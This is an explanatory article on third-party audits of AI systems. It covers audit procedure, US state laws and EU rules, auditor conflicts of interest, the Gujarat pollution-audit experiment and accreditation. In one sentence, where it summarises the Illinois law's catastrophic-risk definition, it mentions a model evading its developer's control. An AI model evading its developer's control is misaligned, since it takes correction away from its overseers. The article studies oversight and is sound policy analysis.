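# Third-party AI audits and certification: who audits, how often, and what records an audit needs

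## What an AI audit is and who takes part

A third-party AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI model, product or company by an outside body. The auditor compares its findings with criteria stated in advance and reports a conclusion. Customers, regulators and insurers can then rely on that conclusion instead of doing their own inspection. They could seldom do one themselves, because much of the relevant information is confidential and most of it takes an expert to understand.

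AI auditing is a recent practice, and the laws governing it are even more recent. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful models, according to the law firm Cooley. Two months later California enacted two laws about the auditors.

An employer that gets several thousand job applications a year might screen them with a tool it rents from a software vendor. The tool scores each application and passes on those above a cut-off that the employer sets. The vendor pays another company for access to a foundation model, which is a model trained for many uses that others build products on (called a "general-purpose AI model" in EU law), and adds its own instructions, scoring rules and interface. The vendor's tool is a downstream product, and the employer, which uses the tool in its own work, is the deployer. All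 three companies therefore influence which applicants are rejected, and any of them could be the auditee, the organisation being audited.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

People use the word "audit" loosely in AI, often for any test an outsider runs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats auditing as one of several closely related practices within third-party assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, uses the word more strictly. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate, or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

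An evaluation is a test of what a model or product does. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of organisations. Someone who feeds a thousand applications to the screening tool and counts the rejections has evaluated it. To turn this into an audit, the tester would also need a stated criterion for a bad result, a check that the version tested is the version in use, and a conclusion that someone signs. Evaluations supply evidence for audits, but an audit of a company's procedures may include few or none.

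A certificate is a third party's formal statement, valid for a set time, that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. Many audits end without one. Under the Illinois law, for example, the auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the lead auditor signs it, but the developer gets no certificate.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues point to product-testing laboratories, which outside accreditation bodies check for competence against recognised standards. The EU has a related institution, the notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to carry out third-party conformity assessment. Conformity assessment is the EU's term for checking that a product meets its legal requirements.

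### First, second and third parties

When a vendor tests its own tool before release, the review is first-party, even if a separate internal audit department does the testing. Brundage and colleagues consider such departments too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own.

An employer may test a hiring tool on last year's applications before signing the contract, or send the vendor a long questionnaire. This is second-party review, because the employer has an interest in the product as its user. It is still second-party review if a consultant does it on the employer's behalf. A third party is independent of both the maker and the user.

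Laws do not always require an outside assessor. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves the conformity assessment of a hiring tool to the company that provides it, so a tool could satisfy the Act without any independent body examining it. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues for outside assessment because outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest and bring different expertise. It adds that it remains notoriously hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know, a difficulty that independence does not remove.

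California's law on registering auditors, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system or model "on behalf of a third party". "Third party" here seems to mean the auditor's client, whereas in the Illinois statute and in ordinary usage it means the auditor.

### Four questions about one hiring tool

A client who asks for "an audit of the hiring tool" could mean at least four things:

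1. Does the developer of the foundation model follow its own published safety rules?
2. Does the tool, as the vendor sells it, score applicants fairly and on matters relevant to the job?
3. Does the vendor manage its AI work properly, with people responsible for finding and fixing faults?
4. In this employer's own hiring last year, did the tool turn away some groups more often than others?

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. For example, an Illinois audit would cover the developer's safety rules, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind,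 such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A developer could therefore pass the audit in full even if its model consistently ranked female job applicants below male ones.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would attest to the vendor's management procedures but would not include test results for the tool.

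A hiring tool's results can also differ between the vendor's test and the employer's use because the employer sets a different cut-off score. Auditors of hiring tools often compute an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the vendor tests its tool at a middling cut-off, and 50% of men and 45% of women pass. The impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. The employer has far too many applicants and sets a higher cut-off, which 10% of men and 8% of women pass. The ratio is now 0.80, although neither the model nor the tool has changed. A small gap in average scores affects the ratio more at a high cut-off, and the vendor's test, though honest, would not have revealed this.

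Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

### From engagement letter to published report

Suppose the employer brings in an audit firm to find out how its own hiring turned out. Brundage and colleagues set out a standard sequence of steps for auditing frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, and most of those steps also apply to a hiring tool.

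The auditor and the audited organization begin by signing an engagement letter, a contract that sets the audit's objectives, its scope and the auditor's responsibilities. Few audit firms have every skill an AI audit needs. An accounting firm might bring in a specialist in AI testing, or a testing firm might bring in an employment lawyer, but one lead auditor should be responsible for the whole audit, including any subcontracted work.

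The audit's criteria determine what can count as a failure. If the criterion is that the vendor has a policy against bias, a vendor with such a policy will pass even if its tool is biased. A numerical criterion, such as a minimum impact ratio for each group, would be better for the employer's audit. Suitable criteria are easier to find for hiring tools than for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted set of criteria for frontier models with enough detail, and they expect auditors to draw on regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. The Californian legislature seems to have seen the same difficulty, since AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

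Scope is the written statement of what the audit covers. The employer's scope might cover version 3 of the tool, all applications for warehouse and office jobs in one calendar year, and differences by sex and ethnicity. It should also list what the audit leaves out, such as whether the vendor stores applicants' data securely. If the auditor discovers halfway through that the employer also uses the tool to screen interns, someone has to decide whether to include them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit, since a company can use a narrow one to technically keep its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined.

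The auditor then collects evidence. In this case, it includes records of who applied, what score each person got and who went forward, as well as the history of cut-off settings and the vendor's documentation. The auditor also interviews the recruiters, which may reveal that they ignore the scores on busy days. Managers may sign written representations, which are formal statements confirming particular facts. These are the weakest evidence because they are the auditee's own word.

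Testing comes after. The auditor recalculates the selection rates from the raw records, and might also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, the measures and the threshold for success before any results come in, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards. They ask for several other checks:

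- The auditor should confirm that the system under test matches the one in use, including its settings.
- The test should measure what it claims to measure. Paired names, for example, detect a reaction to names, and a tool that marks down career breaks would pass.
- Conditions should resemble real use. Tidy applications that the auditor has written for the purpose may not behave like the ones people send.
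- The company should agree not to keep the test material or train on it without the auditor's consent, or the next test will be worthless.

The auditee sees the findings in draft. This stage is necessary because auditors get facts wrong, but it is easy to abuse. If the employer shows that 300 of the "rejected" applicants had withdrawn, the auditor should recalculate. If the employer argues that an impact ratio of 0.80 is nothing to worry about, it is disputing the conclusion rather than the facts, and the auditor may disagree. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies set points at which to correct errors and supply missing context, and recording their objections and the auditor's replies. Any remaining disputes could go to arbitration without delaying the rest of the audit for long.

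The auditor can now reach a conclusion and write the report. Brundage and colleagues say the report should include the scope and any exclusions, with reasons; the assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give; the conclusion, with any reservations; the reasoning; and recommendations. The two state laws overlap with different parts of this list. Illinois requires a description of every material deviation from the law, a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, the audit's method, and the names of those who worked on it. Unlike Illinois, California's AB 1405 requires a description of the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This description may be the most useful part of the report for a reader deciding how far to trust a clean result.

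The laws also differ on who can read the audit report. Under AB 1405, the auditor delivers the report to the auditee, and no one is required to publish it. In Illinois, the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

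Follow-up is the part of an audit that the law covers least. Both states expect the auditor to suggest remedies for any faults it finds, but neither statute sets a deadline for adopting them. An Illinois developer that breaks its own safety framework does, however, risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. In the hiring example, proper follow-up would mean that the auditor returns to repeat the calculations after the employer has changed the cut-off or the vendor has adjusted the scoring.

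### Where the practice came from

Most of this procedure comes from financial auditing. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required registered companies to appoint auditors, and since the 1930s US securities law has required companies that sell shares to the public to provide independently audited accounts. AI auditors have borrowed the signed opinion and the idea of materiality. An error is material if it is large enough to change the audit's conclusion or the decision of someone relying on that conclusion.

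The test laboratory and the safety mark come from product certification. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment for fire risk in Chicago in 1894, and Brundage and colleagues report that its mark now appears on 22 billion products a year. They describe a mixed system in the EU, where manufacturers may declare that their own products conform, based on tests and documentation, but a notified body must review high-risk products.

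Supporters of AI audits rely heavily on a comparison with accountants. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, argues that accounting firms risk their reputation every time they sign off on a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. The example also counts against the argument, because fear for its reputation did not stop Andersen from signing. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

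The comparison is also strained because accountants work from detailed, long-settled rules, while an AI auditor, as Cooley points out, has to assess judgements about model safety, decisions to deploy, and whether measures against risk work. The vendor's hiring tool may also be running on a different model a few months after its audit, whereas a toaster stays the same after it passes its test.

### The main regimes and their dates

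Sources disagree on when the Illinois act, SB 315, takes effect. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Cooley says the whole act starts on 1 January 2028. That date is correct for the audits, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the statute requires large developers to have a disclosure statement on file from that day.

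In California, SB 813 lets auditors apply for state designation as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit, and a California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 is stricter because it bars unregistered persons from conducting some audits, but only audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law. The Transparency Coalition's summary describes a broader ban that covers all AI audits.

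According to the National Law Review, the EU has postponed its rules for AI in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's timeline lists the same new date for these rules, and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI inside regulated products.

| Regime | Legal status | Coverage | Start date |
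|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State law; audits mandatory | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million | Act: 1 January 2027. Audits: 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| California SB 813 | State law; voluntary | Auditors that seek state designation | Act: 1 January 2027. State agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 |
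| California AB 1405 | State law; registration mandatory | Anyone offering, selling or conducting audits of AI controls necessary for compliance with state law | Registration: 1 January 2029 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | City law; audits mandatory | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city | In effect 1 January 2023; enforcement since 5 July 2023 |
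| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | EU regulation; conformity assessment mandatory, by the provider or a notified body | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI, including hiring tools | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Digital Services Act | EU regulation; audits mandatory | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Late August 2023 for the first designated services |
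| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard; certification voluntary | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Published December 2023 |

As of December 2026, only the New York City law and the Digital Services Act require anyone on this list to have an independent audit, and the Digital Services Act is not specifically about AI. If the employer in the example hires in New York City, it needs a bias audit of the tool now. A vendor selling in the EU has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules. If the model developer is large enough, it must have its first Illinois audit in 2028, which will cover catastrophic risk, not hiring. The two California laws regulate auditors and require nothing of the employer, the vendor or the developer.

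## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most AI audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois will keep this arrangement for its mandatory audits, in which the developer hires the auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations of frontier models usually happen because the developer invited the evaluator or commissioned the work.

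Illinois forbids paying an auditor only for a clean result, which would be the most blatant abuse. But money can influence the conclusion even when the auditor gets the same fee whatever it finds.

### How a fixed fee can bend a finding

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool asks two audit firms for proposals. One plans to compare selection rates by sex and ethnicity at the vendor's default cut-off score. The other also wants to try several cut-offs and check how the tool treats career breaks. They charge the same, and the vendor picks the first. Nobody has been dishonest, but if other vendors choose the same way, the firms that test less thoroughly will get most of the work.

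Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, which investors relied on.

An auditor that has won a contract will probably want to keep it. In an invented example, the vendor pays $50,000 a year and has a 90% chance of renewing after a favourable report but only a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor 0.4 × $50,000, or $20,000, in expected revenue next year. If a falsely favourable report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would lose the auditor $1 million of business, the expected loss is $50,000. The auditor is therefore better off reporting honestly, but only by $30,000.

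Consulting can reverse this incentive. If the auditor also sells the vendor $200,000 of advice a year, and an annoyed vendor would cancel both contracts, the expected cost of a critical report is 0.4 × $250,000, or $100,000. Softening the report then becomes more profitable. One remedy is to ban auditors from consulting for vendors they audit. Another is to check auditors' work more often, since a 20% chance of exposure would raise the expected loss from a false report to $200,000.

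Few auditors would make this calculation, and most shading of results is probably smaller than outright falsification. An auditor has to decide whether to count applicants who withdrew, or whether an impact ratio of 0.79 fails a threshold of 0.80 or is "broadly in line" with it. An auditor who wants the contract renewed can settle each of these questions in the client's favour and sincerely believe each decision is right.

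AI auditors also depend on developers for access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A firm that only does audits could not survive without official relationships with developers, and an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models has little to sell once the main developers stop inviting it. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood Research agreed that this dependence is concerning, but said that Redwood mostly avoids it because it could survive without such relationships.

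The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, says that developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the company with the most to lose from it, though there may be good technical reasons for doing so. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

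In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them access similar to employees'. Embedded evaluators would see more, but they would work on the developer's premises and under its terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that too much developer control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment.

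### The Gujarat experiment

It is usually hard to tell whether auditors give in to such pressures, because nobody repeats their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which the researchers had others repeat the auditors' work. It is the best evidence available on what happens when the auditee no longer chooses and pays the auditor.

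Gujarat's High Court had required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those fees, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples they reported.

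The researchers worked with the regulator and took in all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. This covered the average cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
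3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

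Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' measurements with the backcheck measurements of the same pollutants at the same plants.

The old system had produced largely fictional results. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates in chimney gas, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the backchecks.

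Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not disappear. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the reform than at plants under the old rules. The reform therefore did not work mainly by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

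Pollution also fell: about six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

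The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the plants under the reform got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no randomised comparison supports this. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without backchecks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

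The researchers tentatively estimate gross costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, based on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that the backcheckers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief on the study's use in policy, the researchers later promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and with the US Environmental Protection Agency.

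### What carries over to AI

The basic conflict is the same, because the auditee chooses the auditor and the auditor would like to be chosen again. Gujarat had already tried several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. False reports were common under the old system even though all these rules applied to the plants.

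The 80% figure, however, should not be expected to carry over to AI audits. Plants in Gujarat could make payment depend on the report's findings, which Illinois forbids, and audit fees were often too low to cover the work. An AI audit market with proper fees may have less false reporting to remove, but it may also have more of the subtle kind, which is harder to measure.

Backchecks need something that two people can measure in the same way. The hiring tool comes close, because a second auditor with the same application records and counting rules should get the same impact ratios, and a large difference would be hard to excuse. A frontier developer's safety framework has no measurement comparable to a chimney reading. Two auditors could honestly disagree about whether the developer took adequate precautions against biological misuse, and paying auditors for agreement could then teach them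 to guess what the second auditor will say. A backcheck could still establish whether the first auditor ran the tests it described and opened the files it cited.

Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the sample in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it had room for. Few organisations could audit a frontier developer, and a new auditor might need months to understand the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. The auditee still wouldn't choose its auditor, but the auditor would have more time to become friendly with the people it is examining.

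Finally, the plants had a reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could shut plants down. More truthful AI audits would have less effect if no one acted on their findings.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

The independence clause in the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. The act also requires the auditor's report to describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and to list any that its staff have.

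This prohibits an auditor from owning shares in the developer or receiving a bonus for a clean report. The developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year without giving a reason. The clause does not mention consulting. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott, interprets the clause as allowing no financial interest except payment for the audit. Under that interpretation, a separate consulting contract might be illegal. But the act does not define "financial interest", so a developer could argue that buying advice from its auditor gives neither company an interest in the other.

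An explicit ban on selling other services to audit clients would be clearer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that followed the Enron scandal, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. It is hard to separate auditing from advice, because a useful audit report recommends improvements and the client will naturally ask how to make them. A ban also does little about consulting that the auditor hopes to sell after the audit relationship ends.

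Limiting the share of revenue an auditor may get from one client makes losing that client less damaging, but the limit is harder to meet in a small market. If no client may provide more than 15% of an auditor's revenue (an invented limit), the auditor needs at least seven clients. That is easy for a firm that audits hiring tools, but a specialist in frontier models might not find seven developers. It could earn the rest of its revenue from other work, which would favour large accounting and consulting firms over small technical ones. Even within the limit, an auditor that gets 14% of its revenue from a client still has good reason to please it.

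Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that someone who leaves a developer cannot audit it straight away and an auditor cannot go straight to work for a developer. A waiting period of a year or two makes a job offer less tempting, but it does not stop people from being friends or sharing assumptions about which risks are serious. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), as Kalkar and colleagues quote it, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff and warns of an intellectual "monoculture". A disclosure form would not reveal a risk that both the auditor and the developer had overlooked.

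Charnock and colleagues recommend rotating evaluators to reduce the bias that comes with familiarity. Under rotation, an auditor can't expect to keep a client indefinitely, but it still needs new clients, and they may prefer a lenient auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit had this weakness. The US Congress considered compulsory rotation for financial auditors in 2002 but did not adopt it, even though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, testified in favour.

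Nearly every proposal includes disclosure, probably because it is cheap and excludes no auditors. It works best when the reader has an alternative. An employer that learns its vendor paid the auditor $200,000 for other work can look for a different vendor. Someone whose application the tool rejected has no such option, and even the employer cannot tell how much to adjust the reported impact ratio.

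People should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in it, according to a document that Kalkar and colleagues cite as Stosz and colleagues (2025). The document appears to be AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluators. Its rule covers former employees who kept their shares, an obvious problem in an industry that often pays staff in stock. The rule applies to direct holdings, so it would presumably allow a stake through an investment fund. It also doesn't cover an evaluator who has no shares but whose employer gets most of its income from the developer.

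Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If those terms gave every auditor the same minimum access and the same right to report bad news, the vendor in the earlier example could no longer choose the firm with the narrower plan, though it could still choose one with a reputation for leniency.

### Four ways to pay for an audit

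None of these rules changes who selects the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. The main options differ in whom the auditor has to please.

| Payment design | Auditor's main incentive | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee chooses and pays | Keep the client | Lowest to administer; auditee pays the fee | Lenient auditors win more work |
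| Industry pool pays | Satisfy whoever controls the pool | Shared fees, plus staff to run the pool | Companies withhold money or gain influence over appointments |
| Regulator appoints, auditee pays | Satisfy the regulator | Audit fee, plus regulator's staff and appeals | Political pressure, or a regulator that cannot judge expertise |
| Insurer or buyer pays | Find problems that would cost the payer money | Passed on through premiums or prices; possible duplicate audits | Harm to other people gets little attention |

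In other industries, audited companies still pay their auditors because the arrangement is simple: the company that profits from the product pays for the check, and no new institution is needed. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. The alternatives therefore have a short record, and their weaknesses may be less visible than those of the usual system.

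When companies pay into an industry pool, an auditor's income no longer depends on a fee from the company it audits. This would help the small assessors described in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which are vulnerable to depending directly on the companies they evaluate for money. If contributions are voluntary, however, the pool itself can depend on the companies' continued payments. Meta, for example, put an initial $130 million into a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its content decisions, for six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

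Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a compulsory pool. Companies would pay a fee set by law, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completed stages of work. They would get nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since a bounty on faults would bias them towards finding faults.

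This plan is close to what Gujarat tested, but it uses competitive bidding instead of random assignment. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that it would need legislation and several institutions that do not yet exist. They take the compulsory fee partly from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to inspect financial auditors. That precedent supports only half of the plan, because the fees pay for the board's supervision and public companies still hire their own auditors.

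In the third design, a regulator appoints the auditor and the auditee pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo an independent review by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. This design costs less to set up than a pool and suits occasional investigations, such as one prompted by complaints about a hiring tool. For yearly audits, the regulator would need staff who can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, and the auditors would have a new reason to avoid findings that embarrass the regulator.

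Evidence from credit ratings gives some support for having buyers pay for audits. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. But if 200 employers rent the same hiring tool, each would prefer that another employer paid for the audit. The vendor could also refuse to let a buyer's auditor see its records. And an employer may not want to learn that its own hiring was discriminatory, especially if a rejected applicant could later obtain the report.

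Insurers have less of a conflict of interest, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. They would examine the hiring tool for faults likely to lead to claims, and care less about unfairness that applicants never discover or cannot prove. An insurer can also avoid the expense by excluding AI from its policies, and Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments for permission to do this.

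For hiring tools, it looks feasible to assign auditors from a compulsory pool and backcheck their work, since the results are easy to recalculate and many firms have the statistical skills. For frontier developers, a regulator or fund could assign an auditor from a short list for several years at a time. This differs more from the Gujarat design, so the evidence for it is weaker.

### The shortage of independent experts

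One objection to strict independence rules is that they could exclude most of the people able to do the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire. Someone who has helped to build a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be, but probably owns shares in the company that built it, has former colleagues there, or both. If the rules exclude everyone like this, the remaining auditors may be independent but miss those weaknesses.

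The objection is strongest for frontier models, and it is a reason to be careful about blanket bans. A person with shares in one developer could in principle audit another, although a shareholder in a competitor stands to gain from a bad result. Audit firms can bring in outside specialists, so a former employee could explain a developer's systems to the audit team while a lead auditor without ties to the company decides the conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of their fund to pay for training and support new entrants, which should ease the shortage, but not before the first Illinois audits are due.

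The objection is much weaker against changing who appoints the auditor and checking a sample of the work. In Gujarat, these two changes, together with proper fees, greatly reduced false reports by audit firms that were still filing unreliable reports for other clients under the old system.

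## Who approves the auditors

A firm with no ties to the hiring-tool vendor may still not know how to test the tool, and an employer that reads the firm's report will seldom be able to tell. In most places, any firm can sell AI audits without approval. Where approval exists, it may come from a private accreditation body, a national authority or a state agency, and they check quite different things.

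### The chain behind an ISO certificate

The vendor may show the employer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the vendor manages its AI work. The body that issued the certificate should have passed an examination by another body, which should have passed one too.

| Organisation | Standard it must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body |
| Certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation body |
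| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies from other countries |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of every kind of management system, from product quality to information security. It bars them from selling advice on management systems and from letting anyone who worked on an audit decide whether to grant the certificate. It also requires competent staff but is too general to define what an auditor of AI needs to know.

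ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds those requirements. ISO (2025), which publishes these standards jointly with the electrical standards body IEC, explains that the new standard supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1. The reason it gives is that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles ethics, data quality, risk and transparency in AI. The standard's contents page lists generic and specific technical competence requirements, a clause on how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and rules for using outside auditors and technical experts, so a certifier without a machine-learning specialist can bring one in.

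The standard gives as many pages to audit time as to all its other requirements combined. One annex on audit time is binding, and another contains worked examples. This emphasis makes sense because auditors' days are probably a certifier's main cost, and the easiest way for a certifier to undercut its competitors is to send fewer people for less time.

ISO published 42001 in December 2023, and certifiers could issue certificates under it for about 19 months before any international standard defined what their auditors should know about AI. A certificate from 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of a competent audit than one issued after auditors had such a standard.

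Accreditation is usually voluntary, and an unaccredited firm can issue a 42001 certificate. The employer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate and check that the accreditation covers AI management systems, since a certifier may be accredited only for something else. Accreditation bodies read a sample of the certifier's files and watch some of its audits. They do not repeat the audits, so a certifier that keeps tidy files may pass even if it missed something at the vendor's office.

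A certifier pays the body that accredits it, which creates the same conflict of interest described in the previous section, one level up. EU law reduces the problem by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which must not operate for profit. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete for certifiers' business.

### Notified bodies in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a firm needs government approval to assess AI systems as a notified body. Each member state names a notifying authority, and a firm applies to the authority in its own country. The application describes the kinds of AI system the firm wants to assess. An accreditation certificate is useful but not compulsory, because the firm can prove its competence with other documents.

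If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it is not. The firm must be independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors, and it must not help design the systems or advise on them. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission lists every designated body, with the tasks it may carry out, in a public database called NANDO. Countries add and remove bodies, so a company should check the database before it hires one.

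Many people believe that every high-risk AI system needs a notified body. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the uses it lists as high-risk do not:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider, through internal control |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies EU-recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
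| Biometric systems, if those standards do not exist or the provider applies them only in part | A notified body |
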